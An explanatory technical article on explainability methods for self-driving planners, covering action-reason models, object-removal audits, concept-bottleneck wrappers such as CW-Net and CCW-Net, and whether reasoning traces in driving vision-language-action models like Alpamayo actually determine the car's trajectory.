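A current example is the decision-aware model that Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) present in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model…*. They argue that earlier networks gave reasons without information about their own decision. Their model works in these steps:

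1. An image network extracts features at several scales, so that a distant traffic light and a nearby bus both register.
2. Attention layers strengthen some features and some image locations and weaken others.
3. An action head turns the result into four probabilities, one per action.
4. A reason head receives the features together with those four probabilities, and outputs a probability for each of the 21 reasons. The model reports any action or reason above 0.5.

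The combined output is *M*(*x*) = (*M*_a(*x*), *M*_r(*x*, *M*_a(*x*))), where *M*_a is the action head and *M*_r is the reason head. Grad-CAM draws a heat map for this output.

Hosseini Azad and colleagues introduced the Joint F1 score to check whether the right actions come with the right reasons. They accept 33 of the 84 possible action-reason pairs as logical, such as "stop" with "obstacle: rider". The overall score is the average of each image's F1 on these pairs. The mean score is the average of each pair type's F1, so rare pairs count as much as common ones.

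The model scored 0.487 overall and 0.368 on the mean, compared with 0.462 and 0.319 for an earlier model, NLE-DM. For reasons alone it scored 0.551, the best in the comparison. Its overall action score of 0.710 was below the 0.734 that Xu and colleagues had reached six years earlier. It scored zero on some rare reasons, including "obstacle: others", which would presumably cover a plume of steam.

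Hosseini Azad and colleagues interpret an F1 score of 0.487 to mean that the model made the right decision for the right reason in 48.73 per cent of cases, but an F1 score is not a share of cases. If an image's labels contain two valid pairs of decision and reason, and the model finds one of them and gives no false answers, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. The image then scores 0.67, even though the answer is incomplete.

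### What agreement with human labels shows

A high score would show that the model's reasons match what people say when they look at the same picture. Comparing the model's reasons with people's labels has some value because it would reveal faults such as reporting "road is clear" when a pedestrian is ahead.

Agreement with the annotator's label doesn't show that the reported reason caused the action. Suppose a car stops at a red light behind a van, and the network reacts only to the van's brake lights. If it reports "traffic light", its answer matches the label and counts as correct. At the next red light, with no vehicle ahead, the same network might drive through. In the steam case, by contrast, a model that truthfully reported an obstacle it had detected would be marked wrong because the annotator saw an empty road.

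Results from both teams suggest that the connection between actions and reasons can be loose. Xu and colleagues also trained a network to give reasons without choosing actions, and it scored 0.418 on reasons, almost the same as the full model's 0.422. In the decision-aware model, the action probabilities do feed into the reasons. When the team trained a version that received the correct actions from the labels, its score on reasons rose from 0.551 to 0.607. But information flows only from the action to the reason, so the reason head takes no part in the decision it explains. If the action is wrong, the head may simply produce a reason that fits it.

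The labels also have faults. Hosseini Azad and colleagues show a snowy street where the annotator marked a right turn as possible although there was no lane to turn into. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a clean-up of BDD-OIA that removed duplicates and images with missing or empty labels. The clean-up left 7,946 training images, about half of the original 16,082.

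### Removing objects in simulation

A counterfactual test can remove one object from the scene and rerun the model. This is easiest with a planner that takes a list of objects instead of images, because deleting an entry doesn't leave a gap in a picture that has to be filled in. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) did this in more than 80,000 simulated scenes with PlanT 2.0, an object-list planner, and used the results to check the planner's attention weights.

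For each object *o*, they measured the change in planned speed, Δ*v*, and the average distance between the old and new paths, ADE. They then calculated

*R* = max(Δ*v* / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

and called the object relevant if *R* was above 1. The two divisors are a noise floor. PlanT's output shifts a little if someone merely reorders the list, and 99 per cent of those shifts are smaller than these values. If deleting a slow car raises the planned speed by 4 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 metres, *R* is the larger of 2.0 and 0.2, so the car is relevant.

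Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ranked the objects by attention and flagged those above the first clear drop in attention. The table gives results for the method that found the most relevant objects. This method adds up attention across the whole network. The first two columns of figures use a lenient cut-off and the last uses a strict one, so each column shows the method near its best.

| Road | Relevant objects found, if the scene has one | Relevant objects found, if it has two | Flagged objects that were relevant, if the method flags one |
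|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane each way | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes each way | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes each way | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

In one junction scene, attention picked out the car directly ahead, which was leaving the junction and had no effect, and missed a vehicle crossing the planned path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest this happens because PlanT learned to imitate a rule-based driver that sets its speed based on the object in front, so attention goes to that position whether or not the object there matters.

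The low figures in the last column are partly due to the high noise floor. A car that lowers the planned speed by 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) counts as irrelevant, though a passenger would probably feel the difference. The missed objects are harder to excuse, because each changed the plan by more than the noise floor. When there are two relevant objects, the method finds about half of them, which is a poor result for a method meant to show why a car slowed down.

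### Erasing objects from camera images

Models that take in camera images need a more elaborate edit. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) audited Alpamayo 1, an open vision-language-action model from the chip company NVIDIA, on 210 street scenes from Boston and Singapore. Detection software found the objects in each front-camera image, and a second program traced their outlines. An image generator then erased one object at a time and painted in a plausible background, which avoids the black shapes of 2017. This produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.

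Alpamayo's output varies from run to run, so Panda and colleagues took several sampled trajectories for each image and averaged them. They compared the average trajectory before and after the edit at each of its *T* points:

AD = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*p*ₜ(edited) − *p*ₜ(original)‖

FD is the same distance measured only at the last point. If erasing a pedestrian moves three successive points by 0, 0.5 and 1 metre, AD is 0.5 metres and FD is 1 metre. Both are calculated like displacement errors, but they compare the model with itself rather than with a human driver.

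The average results for each type of object look sensible. Erasing a bus moved the trajectory by 0.663 metres, a truck by 0.505, a traffic light by 0.482, a person by 0.458 and a car by 0.348. Among the 119 traffic lights whose colour the software could determine, erasing a red one moved the trajectory over three times as far as erasing a green one (0.758 against 0.229 metres). Red lights should matter more because a car can usually go if a red light disappears, while losing a green one should change little.

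The rankings look much less sensible in individual scenes. A pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. The rankings also changed when Panda and colleagues repeated the audit with different random seeds. Of the objects in the top three, 14.6 per cent kept their exact rank and 39.7 per cent stayed in the top three. With about 15 objects per image, chance alone would keep perhaps a fifth or a quarter of them there. The ranking therefore carries some information, but a single run is not reliable enough to tell a passenger or an investigator which object made the car brake.

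Object size also complicates the comparison. The top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second-ranked 13,932. Large vehicles probably do matter more, but erasing one also repaints more of the picture, which could itself have an effect. A useful control would be to repaint an equally large patch of empty road or wall and measure the shift.

The test conditions were also unlike normal driving. Panda and colleagues blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, so it had no side view and no information about movement. The instability may be smaller when Alpamayo has its full input, but that needs testing. They also tested only one model on one dataset.

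### Following a removal through the model

To find where in the model an erased object made a difference, Panda and colleagues then ran each pair of images through Alpamayo and compared its internal values layer by layer. Alpamayo has a vision encoder, a language model and a trajectory expert, which turns the language model's result into a path. The difference barely changed across the first 15 or so of the language model's 36 layers. After that, it grew for buses and, less strongly, for trucks, but stayed near zero for cars.

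They paid special attention to the handoff, the last set of values before the trajectory expert takes over. For each removal, they noted whether the change at the handoff and the change in the accuracy of the model's best trajectory were each above or below the median. Both were above in 33.0 per cent of cases and both below in 33.1 per cent. In 16.9 per cent, the change at the handoff was above the median and the change in accuracy below it, and in another 16.9 per cent the reverse was true.

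These shares are less striking when compared with chance. Splitting at the median puts half of the cases on each side, so each of the four groups would hold a quarter if the handoff and the output were unrelated. The two agreed in about 66 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, which points to a real but loose connection.

The cases where the output changed but the handoff barely did matter most for explanation, because an engineer who monitored only the handoff would have missed them. In one scene the trajectory moved by up to 1.18 metres with almost no change at the handoff. Panda and colleagues conclude that the influence took another route through the model, and that the trajectory expert greatly amplifies tiny differences. Random variation between samples might also account for some of these cases.

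The team also tried to read object names from the language model's internal values, using a technique that converts each layer's state into word probabilities, but found nothing usable. The word "bus" even became slightly more likely after the bus had gone. With these methods, the team could detect that something had changed inside the model but could not tell what the change meant.

### Where single removals fall short

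Erasing one object at a time fails when two objects would each have been enough to cause the car's action. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and the light is red, the car still stops when either one is erased, so neither would appear to matter. Panda and colleagues raise this problem themselves, with a person on a crossing and two red signals. Erasing pairs would help, but a scene with 15 objects has 105 pairs, and every edit requires another run of the model. An engineer could run these tests overnight, but they would probably take too long for a message to a passenger during the drive.

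Object removal can also test a model's written explanation of its decision. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes edits that erase the objects named in a reasoning trace. But even a clean result identifies only the object. Erasing the plume from the night drive would show that the car braked because of it, but not that the software had classified steam as a solid object. The engineer has to fix that misclassification, and finding it requires internal values that a person can read.

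## How can a planner's decision be tied to reasons a person can read?

A concept bottleneck makes some of a network's internal values readable by giving them names. The network first estimates a list of concepts, which are features or situations a person understands, and then produces its answer from those estimates alone. Koh and colleagues proposed such models in 2020. Their bird classifier estimates attributes such as "has yellow belly" before it names the species.

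A company with a working planner is unlikely to want to rebuild it around a list of concepts. The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from MIT and Motional, instead adds a concept bottleneck to the existing planner. The 2024 preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues) describes the method, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026. The concepts include "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the car can display their values as it drives.

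### From trajectory scores to concept scores

The original planner scores a set of candidate trajectories and picks the one with the highest score. Let *x* be the system's picture of the road and τᵢ the *i*-th candidate. In simplified notation, the planner computes

*z*ᵢ = *f*(*x*, τᵢ)

*r*ᵢ = *h*(*z*ᵢ)

Here *f* is all the layers except the last, *z*ᵢ is a long list of unlabelled numbers, *h* is the last layer, and *r*ᵢ is the score, which engineers call the reward. Someone who wants to know why the car chose to stop can learn from the scores only that stopping scored highest.

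CW-Net keeps *f*, removes *h* and puts two new parts in its place:

*c*ᵢ = *g*(*z*ᵢ)

*r̂*ᵢ = *q*(*c*ᵢ)

The concept classifier *g* turns the unlabelled numbers into one value between 0 and 1 for each concept. The new reward layer *q* turns those values into a score *r̂*ᵢ for each trajectory, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest score. Because *q* receives only the concept values, one trajectory can score higher than another only if at least one of their concept values differs.

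The team froze *f*, so training changes only *g* and *q*. Training uses two signals, which in outline combine as

*L* = *L*_imitation + λ*L*_concept

The imitation term penalises the new planner when its driving decisions differ from the original's. The concept term penalises *g* when its values disagree with labels on recorded scenes, and λ sets the weight of this term. A common penalty for a concept with value *c* is −log *c* when the concept is present and −log(1 − *c*) when it is absent. For a scene with a cyclist nearby, a value of 0.9 for "close to cyclist" would give a penalty of 0.11, and a value of 0.4 would give 0.92. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data for the *Nature* version held 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts.

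Freezing *f* preserves what the original planner learned, along with any gaps. If nothing in *z*ᵢ depends on cyclists, training cannot make *g* detect them reliably. This is a disadvantage in a product but useful for diagnosis, because a concept whose value stays low when it should be high may point to something the planner never took into account.

The preprint also has a parallel version, in which the original last layer still chooses the trajectory and the concept classifier only reads from the planner. The classifier's explanations are therefore post hoc, and switching it off would not change how the car drives.

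### An illustration with three trajectories

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane and a cyclist is riding in the next lane. The planner has three candidates: keep its speed, stop behind the van, or pull out around it. The concept values, the weights and the third concept below are invented, and the reward layer is a weighted sum, the simplest kind.

| Trajectory | Approaching stopped vehicle (weight +3) | Close to cyclist (weight −4) | Clear road ahead (weight +2) | Score |
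|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.4 |
| Stop behind the van | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Pull out | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 3.2 + 1.8 = −0.8 |

The car stops, and the screen shows a weight of 0.9 for "approaching stopped vehicle". In this example, a high weight means that the trajectory responds to the situation as a good driver would, by slowing down, rather than that approaching a stopped vehicle is desirable.

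To check whether the concept changed the decision, an engineer can set it to zero for all three candidates. The scores become 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, and the car keeps its speed. Setting "close to cyclist" to zero instead gives 2.2, 2.9 and 2.4, so the car still stops. The cyclist therefore wasn't the reason for stopping, although it does explain why pulling out scored so badly.

This counterfactual test takes much less work than erasing a cyclist from a camera image, because nobody has to paint in a background and only the small reward layer has to run again. But it tests only the effect of a concept value, so someone still has to check whether the value reflects a cyclist on the road.

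### Three tests on a private track

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove the car on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. The car used an earlier, experimental version of Motional's learned planner, which performed competitively but had "notable gaps" (Tomov, 2026, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*). Those gaps were useful in the tests because they produced behaviour that a driver could easily misunderstand.

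In the first test, the car stopped near parked cars. This test used the parallel version, so the concepts on the display did not affect the car's decision to stop. The test therefore can't support the claim that CW-Net's explanations are causally faithful. The display may still help a driver anticipate stops if the same concept rises before each one.

The second test involved a phantom stop, a stop for something that isn't there. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the problem. The concept display instead showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was none. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data, and he reports that the explanation helped the team fix the fault.

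The car still stopped when the cone was removed, which is good evidence against the driver's theory. It is weaker evidence for the theory about the imagined vehicle, because something else at that spot, such as a marking or a bend in the lane, could have caused the stop and might also have raised the stopped-vehicle concept. An engineer could test whether the concept led to the stop by lowering its value and seeing whether the car then drives on. To find what raised the concept, the engineer would have to change the scene again.

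In the third test, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, and the driver reasonably concluded that it was stopping for the cyclist. But the display gave a low value for "close to cyclist". The driver became more cautious, and later analysis justified the caution. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the team had not configured the experimental planner to receive cyclists as input. The planner chose trajectories that would have led to a collision, and a backup braking system stopped the car each time.

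The car would have looked cautious to an outside observer, and a screen showing a box around the cyclist would have strengthened that impression. The box would have been accurate, since the system had detected the cyclist. But a driver who trusted the car on this basis would have been unknowingly relying on a single remaining layer of protection.

The display wasn't enough to identify the fault. A low value could mean that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, or that the planner was taking the cyclist into account and the concept classifier had missed it. The display also couldn't show that the backup system had caused the stop, because that system is outside the network that CW-Net wraps. The explanation gave the driver a reason for doubt, but engineers had to find the fault by other means.

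An explanation could also help more with the fault in the cone test, where a high value suggested a specific cause that engineers could investigate. In the cyclist test, the driver had to notice that an expected value was missing, which is harder in traffic, especially when the car has apparently just done the right thing. A display could help by pointing out the mismatch, for example by warning that perception lists a cyclist ahead while the planner's cyclist concept is low.

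### Driving performance and concept accuracy

An extra constraint on the planner could make it drive worse. The preprint tests this on nuPlan, a benchmark that runs planners on scenes from recorded city driving. According to Tomov, CW-Net and top planning algorithms differ by less than 1 per cent in driving capability. Since CW-Net's reward layer can use only the concept values, this suggests that a bottleneck need not make ordinary driving much worse.

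Two planners can have nearly equal averages and fail in different scenes, so the new planner may not always make the same choice as the original. A safety engineer mainly needs to know how often the two disagree in scenes where one choice is dangerous.

The concept values are much less reliable than the driving. In the preprint, the classifier has 54 per cent accuracy, 23 per cent precision and 77 per cent recall when measured against the labels. It found about three in four of the concepts labelled as present, but less than a quarter of its detections matched the labels.

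If all three figures are pooled over the same set of judgements, a concept would be present in roughly 164 out of every 1,000. The classifier would report it in about 548, of which 126 would be right and 422 would be false alarms, and it would miss 38. A program that always answered "absent" would be right about 84 per cent of the time, but would never detect a concept.

MIT News says the *Nature* version can identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. That claim is hard to reconcile with the preprint's figures unless the classifier improved a good deal between versions. The Rundown still mentions classification errors in the validation results accompanying the *Nature* paper.

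A false alarm can have two causes. The planner may be treating the lane as if it held a stopped vehicle, as Tomov believes happened near the cone. The explanation is then faithful to the planner, though wrong about the road, and it reveals an error that an engineer wants to see. Or the classifier may have learned the concept poorly, so that its "approaching stopped vehicle" value also rises at junctions, in shadows or whenever the car slows down. The value would still affect the decision, but its name would mislead readers.

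The accuracy figures can't separate these two cases, because both count as errors. With so many false alarms, though, it seems unlikely that most are faithful reports of a planner's mistake. A single wrong reading means almost nothing at 23 per cent precision, but the same reading at the same spot on every lap is at least worth investigating.

### Whether people predicted the car better

The paper's title refers to mental models, the pictures people form of how a system works and use to predict what it will do. The preprint tested this with 120 participants. The *Nature* version has different studies, and the figures below come from The Rundown's account of that version.

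One online study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, using data from 99 participants who passed attention checks. It measured situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on around the car and what is about to happen. The researchers reported that the concepts improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour in both studies, including for surprising events in the second.

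Speed and steering information is a better comparison for the concepts than a blank screen, because any extra information might make people pay closer attention. But speed and steering describe what the car is already doing, while "approaching stopped vehicle" describes a situation in which cars usually slow down. People could have used that hint even if the concept had no influence on the planner.

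The origin of the recordings makes this a serious possibility. MIT News says the online studies used real driving situations from Las Vegas roads, and The Rundown adds that, for the study of 99 participants, a human drove the car during the team's public-road recordings. The concept values therefore can't have caused the car's movements in those recordings. If people predicted those movements better, the concepts helped by describing the traffic or what a driver was likely to do in it. This would be a real benefit, but an accurate post hoc display could also provide it.

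A more decisive experiment would give one group the concepts from the planner in control and another group concepts from a parallel classifier of similar accuracy. The test scenes should include some where the planner has a fault, like the one with the cyclist. If faithful explanations help people more, the first group should be better at predicting the failures. A third group could get concepts picked at random, which would show how much of the benefit comes from simply having something to read.

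The nine experts are too small a sample to tell us much about engineers in general, and they worked for the company whose planner they were judging. The team's project page, as The Rundown summarises it, describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. It adds that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display must not distract them. The driver in the track tests could think about the cyclist between approaches, but a driver who first meets the problem in traffic may have only a second or two.

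### What causal faithfulness covers

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions" and that this provides "certain guarantees". The main guarantee, which comes from the design of the version where the concepts feed the decision, is that the planner's decision cannot change unless some concept value changes. A saliency map or a separately written explanation doesn't have this property, so CW-Net is an advance on methods that only describe a decision.

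Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". In the cyclist test, however, no concept triggered the braking, because the backup system overrode the planner. The claim would be accurate if it referred only to the planner's chosen trajectory. A display for passengers or drivers should therefore show when something other than the planner is in control.

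CW-Net replaces the original planner's last layer, which creates a new planner that imitates the old one. The new planner uses CW-Net's concepts in its decisions. The concepts can't explain how the original planner decided, because it never used them. An engineer who wants faithful explanations therefore has to let the new planner drive the car.

The hardest problem is that a concept value may carry information its name doesn't cover. In the van example, "close to cyclist" was 0.1 for the trajectory that stops. Suppose that on wet roads this value rises to 0.4, with everything else unchanged. The score for stopping falls to 2.7 − 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.3, which is below the 1.4 for keeping speed, so the car drives on towards the van. The display would still correctly show that there is probably no cyclist. The decision was computed from the concept values, as designed, but its actual cause was the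 wet road.

Researchers call this leakage, and the two training signals can encourage it. The original planner may use many details that the list of concepts leaves out, such as the exact distance to a stop line, the slope of the road or how sharply a lane bends. To imitate the planner's decisions, CW-Net has to pass those details to the reward layer, and it can do so only through the concept values. The labels require the cyclist value to be low when no cyclist is near, but a value that varies between 0.05 and 0.25 stays low and can still carry a lot of information.

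Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would remove most of this hidden detail, but the planner could then no longer distinguish a vehicle 20 metres ahead from one 60 metres ahead unless the list had a concept for each. Longer lists help with that, but they require more labelling and make the display too long to read at a glance. Even after rounding, combinations of values can carry a little hidden information.

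### Training concepts to carry their own weight

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) addresses leakage with a successor to CW-Net, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net). Julie Shah of MIT co-wrote both the CW-Net and CCW-Net papers, so the least favorable results for CW-Net come partly from the group that built it.

CCW-Net also adds new layers to a frozen network, but it can represent each concept by several numbers instead of one. Those numbers form a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. Its length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode details such as how sharp a left turn is. The final layer is built so that a concept of length zero adds nothing of its own to the output.

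Training then adds rules about what happens when someone changes a concept. Let *M*ⱼ be the representation of concept *j*, *h* the final layer (a different function from the *h* above) and *Ŷ* = *h*(*M*) the output, such as a steering command. Let Δⱼ be the change in output when concept *j* alone goes from zero to its actual value, with all the others held at zero. The three main rules are:

- **Necessity.** If concept *j* is absent according to its label, replacing *M*ⱼ with a version that represents its presence should leave the output unchanged. A separate model learns what such versions look like and generates them.
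- **Sufficiency.** The concepts that are present should reproduce the expert's action *Y* by themselves: *h*(0) + Σ Δⱼ = *Y*, where the sum covers only those concepts.
- **Independence.** The contributions should add up without interacting: *Ŷ* − *h*(0) = Σ Δⱼ, where the sum covers all concepts.

Each rule becomes a penalty equal to the square of the error. Suppose the expert steers −0.4 on a left bend, and the network's output is 0 when every concept is zero. A well-behaved network gets −0.4 from "left" and nothing from "straight" or "right". A leaky one might get −0.1 from "left", −0.2 from "straight" and −0.1 from "right". Its output is also −0.4, and it passes the independence test because that output equals the sum of the parts. But it fails the sufficiency test because "left" alone should give −0.4 and gives only −0.1, so the error is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.09.

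Even with these rules, one concept could make the entire contribution when several are present. An optional fourth penalty therefore applies when any concept that is present contributes less than an equal share.

The necessity rule's name is a little misleading. People normally call a cause necessary if the effect disappears without it, but this rule trains the network to ignore a concept that turns on when its label is off. This protects against false alarms, and it works well enough when only one of "left", "right" and "straight" can be true. But on a street, an engineer might switch on "close to cyclist" to test what the planner would do if a cyclist were there. The rule pushes the network towards not reacting, which is the wrong answer.

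### Results in a toy driving task

Rountree and colleagues tested both designs on CarRacing, a simple simulation in which a network sees a small top-down image of a track and controls steering, throttle and brake. The concepts are "left", "right" and "straight", and exactly one applies at a time. Rountree and colleagues reused more than 15,000 frames that Kenny's team had labelled by hand for its own tests.

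The leakage test compares similar frames with different labels, such as a left bend and a straight, where the label for "right" is off in both. It mixes concept values from the two kinds of frame and runs them through the final layer. If replacing only the value for "right" changes the output, that value is carrying information about something other than right turns. The test averages the effects over many matched frames, then calculates what share of the total belongs to the concept whose label is on. It doesn't use the training penalties, so CCW-Net couldn't score well simply because training had optimised the same formula.

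The table gives averages over ten training runs. "Action error" is the mean squared difference between the network's commands and the expert's.

| Network | Effect carried by the active concept | Action error | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-Net | 33.1% | 0.0015 | 90.0% |
| CCW-Net design without the causal rules, one number per concept | 87.5% | 0.0419 | 92.4% |
| CCW-Net, one number per concept | 89.8% | 0.0419 | 92.6% |
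| CCW-Net, 16 numbers per concept | 71.9% | 0.0031 | 92.6% |

With three concepts, we would expect a share of about 33.1 per cent if the effect were spread evenly regardless of the labels. CW-Net's label was correct nine times out of ten, but the labelled concept had no special role in the decision. Every decision did pass through the concept values, as the structure guarantees, but a person who read "left" would have learned little about why the car steered as it did.

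CCW-Net's 89.8 per cent is far better, but its action error is 28 times as high. The typical error in a command is roughly 0.2 instead of 0.04, on controls whose full range is 1 or 2. Rountree and colleagues watched both networks drive and report that both could complete the task. A car can finish a simulated track despite errors of that size, but they would matter a great deal near a cyclist.

The error probably comes from having only one number per concept. Training pushes that number towards 1 on every left bend, so the final layer gets almost the same input for a gentle bend and a sharp one. CW-Net presumably avoids the problem by spreading the missing detail over all three values, which is an example of leakage. When CCW-Net has 16 numbers per concept, the error falls almost to CW-Net's level, but the active concept's share drops to 71.9 per cent.

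Most of the improvement on CarRacing comes from the design of the layers, not the causal rules. With one number per concept, the rules raised the share by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. They seem to help more when each concept has 16 numbers. In another set of runs, with a larger concept encoder, they raised the share from 63.5 to 75.3 per cent. Adding the rules to CW-Net's design brought the share to just 37.2 per cent and increased the action error.

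CCW-Net's results also differed between straights and bends, which the average doesn't show. The active concept accounted for 98.1 per cent of the effect on straights but 74.5 per cent on left bends, where the concept "straight" accounted for most of the rest. An explanation that is reliable mainly on straights would be less useful on the parts of a journey where people have more questions.

The results were better on a second task, in which one simulated aircraft follows another. CCW-Net routed 94.5 per cent of the effect through the active concepts, compared with 50.0 per cent for CW-Net, and the action errors were nearly equal at 0.125 and 0.122. So the loss of precision on CarRacing isn't inevitable. But the aircraft concepts, such as "climb" and "dive", almost describe the commands themselves, which makes the actions easier to explain.

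### Labels, placebos and the road

The aircraft task also included a placebo, an extra concept that should have had no influence. Without the causal rules, the placebo carried 98.2 per cent of the effect. The network still identified the real concepts with accuracies of 95.7 and 99.4 per cent, but it based its output almost entirely on the placebo. The rules reduced the placebo's share to 28.2 per cent. On CarRacing, the placebo carried 34.6 per cent even with the rules.

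Label errors were damaging too. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10 per cent of the CarRacing labels, the active concept's share fell from 75.3 to 61.8 per cent, and at 20 per cent it fell to 44.9. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.4 to 91.7 per cent, so a developer who watched accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Using fewer labels did not reduce the share, which was 77.9 per cent when only a tenth of the data was labelled.

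These results suggest that a company would do better with a small set of carefully checked labels than a huge set with errors. 130 million scenes are too many to label by hand, so CW-Net's road labels presumably come from automatic rules, which make mistakes. For instance, whoever writes a rule for "approaching stopped vehicle" has to decide whether a parked car counts.

Rountree and colleagues didn't test Motional's planner, so none of these percentages applies directly to it. The planner has a different structure and list of concepts, and its leakage could be lower or higher than in the toy task. Motional could probably measure the leakage on its own data, because that needs only the concept values, the final layer and enough labelled scenes that differ in one concept. Until someone does, the track tests are better evidence that CW-Net can suggest useful hypotheses than that its named concepts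 cause the car's decisions.

CCW-Net's causal claims also cover only how a concept's value affects the output, not what on the road produced that value. An engineer investigating the steam would need to test both links. Erasing the plume and rerunning the planner would show whether the value of "approaching stopped vehicle" falls. Restoring the plume and forcing the concept to zero would show whether the car then drives on. If both happen, the engineer has traced the braking from the steam, through the mistaken "approaching stopped vehicle" concept, to the chosen trajectory.

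## When a driving model reasons in words, do the words explain what it does?

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) produce sentences, which can describe things that a fixed list of concepts is unlikely to include, such as steam from a manhole. Sentences can also give a reason for braking, which a saliency map cannot. But most VLAs can choose a path without relying on the text they have just written, whereas CW-Net has to compute its decisions from its concept values.

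### From captions to reasoning traces

The explanations in BDD-X, a 2018 dataset of driving video, come from people who annotated the recordings. The annotators could see that a car slowed near a crossing, but they had to infer why. A model trained on their explanations learns to give reasons that an observer would find sensible.

Wayve, a British self-driving company, came closer to drivers' own reasons. *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator* (S&P Global AutoTechInsight) reports that the company trained its LINGO-1 model on commentary that expert drivers gave while driving. LINGO-1 could also answer questions about a driving scene, according to *Wayve pioneers new AI model for autonomous driving* (White, 2023). The model was "open-loop", so its output did not control the car.

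Wayve's LINGO-2 combined commentary and control in April 2024. IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary* explains that a vision model turns camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model takes these tokens, along with the car's speed and route, and outputs a trajectory and a commentary. Wood (2024), in *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2*, calls it the first VLA tested on public roads. Wayve's announcement, in Automotive World's *Driving with Language*, said the model would help "explain and determine driving behavior". A commentary could explain a turn, by describing it accurately, without influencing it.

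Renz, Chen and colleagues at Wayve (2025) warned in *SimLingo* that a model's answers about driving could be inconsistent with its behaviour unless they are grounded in its actions. Newer VLAs write a reasoning trace before they output a trajectory, so the text at least comes early enough to affect the plan.

### How Alpamayo connects text to action

NVIDIA promotes the traces of its Alpamayo models as a way to make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". The paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by an NVIDIA team, describes how the text and the trajectory come about:

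1. A vision encoder turns the camera images into tokens, and a language model called Cosmos-Reason takes these in with the car's recent motion.
2. The language model writes a short trace that names a driving decision and its cause, for example that the car should move right because a truck blocks the left of the lane.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, receives the language model's internal values for the images, the motion and the trace. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five or ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second.
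4. Equations of motion turn these pairs into a path.

Let *o* be everything the model observes, *z* the trace and *a* the trajectory. The model's output then has the probability

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = π(*z* | *o*) × π(*a* | *z*, *o*)

The trajectory depends on *z*, but also directly on *o*, and nothing in this design stops the action expert from learning to use the images and ignore the text. NVIDIA could remove the direct dependence on *o*, but then the car would have to drive from a sentence like "yield to the cyclist", which doesn't say how far away the cyclist is.

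The newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has a similar design. According to NVIDIA's developer page, an action expert with 2 billion parameters turns the "internal representation" of a 32-billion-parameter reasoner into a trajectory. NVIDIA also recommends using the model as a teacher for compact models that run in the car. If a developer used the teacher's trace to explain what the compact model did, the explanation would be post hoc, even if the teacher's words closely matched its own driving.

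The traces that Alpamayo-R1 learned from have the same limitation as BDD-X, because they are observers' accounts of someone else's decisions. Annotators first watched two seconds of video and listed what might matter. They then watched the next six seconds, labelled the driver's decision, and wrote a sentence linking it to something on their list. This order stopped them from citing events that had not happened yet, a fault in older datasets. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels for the 700,000 video segments by a similar procedure.

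Training on traces improved the driving. On difficult scenes, the NVIDIA team sampled six trajectories per scene and measured how far the best one was from the human driver's path. The average distance was 0.868 metres for a model that wrote traces and 0.994 metres for one that output only trajectories. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent. These results don't show whether the model drove better because it followed its text or because learning to write the text improved the internal values that the action expert uses.

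### Training the trace and the trajectory to agree

After the first stage of training, Alpamayo-R1's reasoning traces often didn't match its trajectories. In one scene, the trace described the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed. The NVIDIA team therefore added a reward for consistency. Software converts the trajectory into simple actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", extracts the intended manoeuvre from the trace, and gives a reward of 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise.

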